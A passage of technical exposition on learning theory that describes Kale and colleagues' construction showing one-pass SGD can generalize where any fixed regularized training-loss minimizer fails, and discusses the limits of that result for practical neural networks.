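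Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, object that the gaps in the first results can be vanishingly small, so SGD might still approximately minimize some penalized loss. Moreover, in Dauber and colleagues' setting, minimizing the loss plus a squared-length penalty learns as well as SGD. Kale and colleagues obtain a stronger separation by requiring only the expected loss to be convex, not the loss on each example. For every regularizer chosen before seeing the data, they construct a problem on which minimizing the penalized training loss leaves a constant error, while one pass of SGD reaches the 1/√n rate.

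The construction produces a misleading training set. Each example has a sign, +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and a random string of zeros and ones that switches coordinates off and on. The loss is the sign times the distance from a target point, measured over the coordinates that are on. The expected loss is convex and has its minimum at the target.

If there are more than 2^n coordinates, some coordinate is likely to be on for every negative example and off for every positive one. Moving the weights far along it lowers the training loss without limit and raises the expected loss. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also keeps the weights away from the target. A single pass of SGD avoids this overfitting because each example is new, so each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss.

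These results rule out a single explanation that covers all convex problems. They don't contradict a theorem about one family of problems, such as the maximum margin for separable data with the logistic loss, because the data and the loss already narrow the possibilities there. Kale and colleagues point out that a regularizer that may depend on the sample can describe any algorithm, since its minimum can be placed at whatever the algorithm returns. These results mean that a proof for networks has to use facts about the data and the architecture.

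The constructions also differ greatly from the networks used in practice. Kale and colleagues give a two-layer ReLU network for which one-pass SGD succeeds and minimizing the training loss fails with probability 0.9. But its first layer connects each input to only one hidden unit, and they leave the extension to fully connected or convolutional networks to future work. Their guarantee for SGD requires the expected loss to slope towards a best solution from every point, which nobody has shown for practical networks. It also covers only a single pass, whereas image classifiers usually train for many. From the second pass on, SGD reuses examples, so its steps follow the training loss, including its traps.
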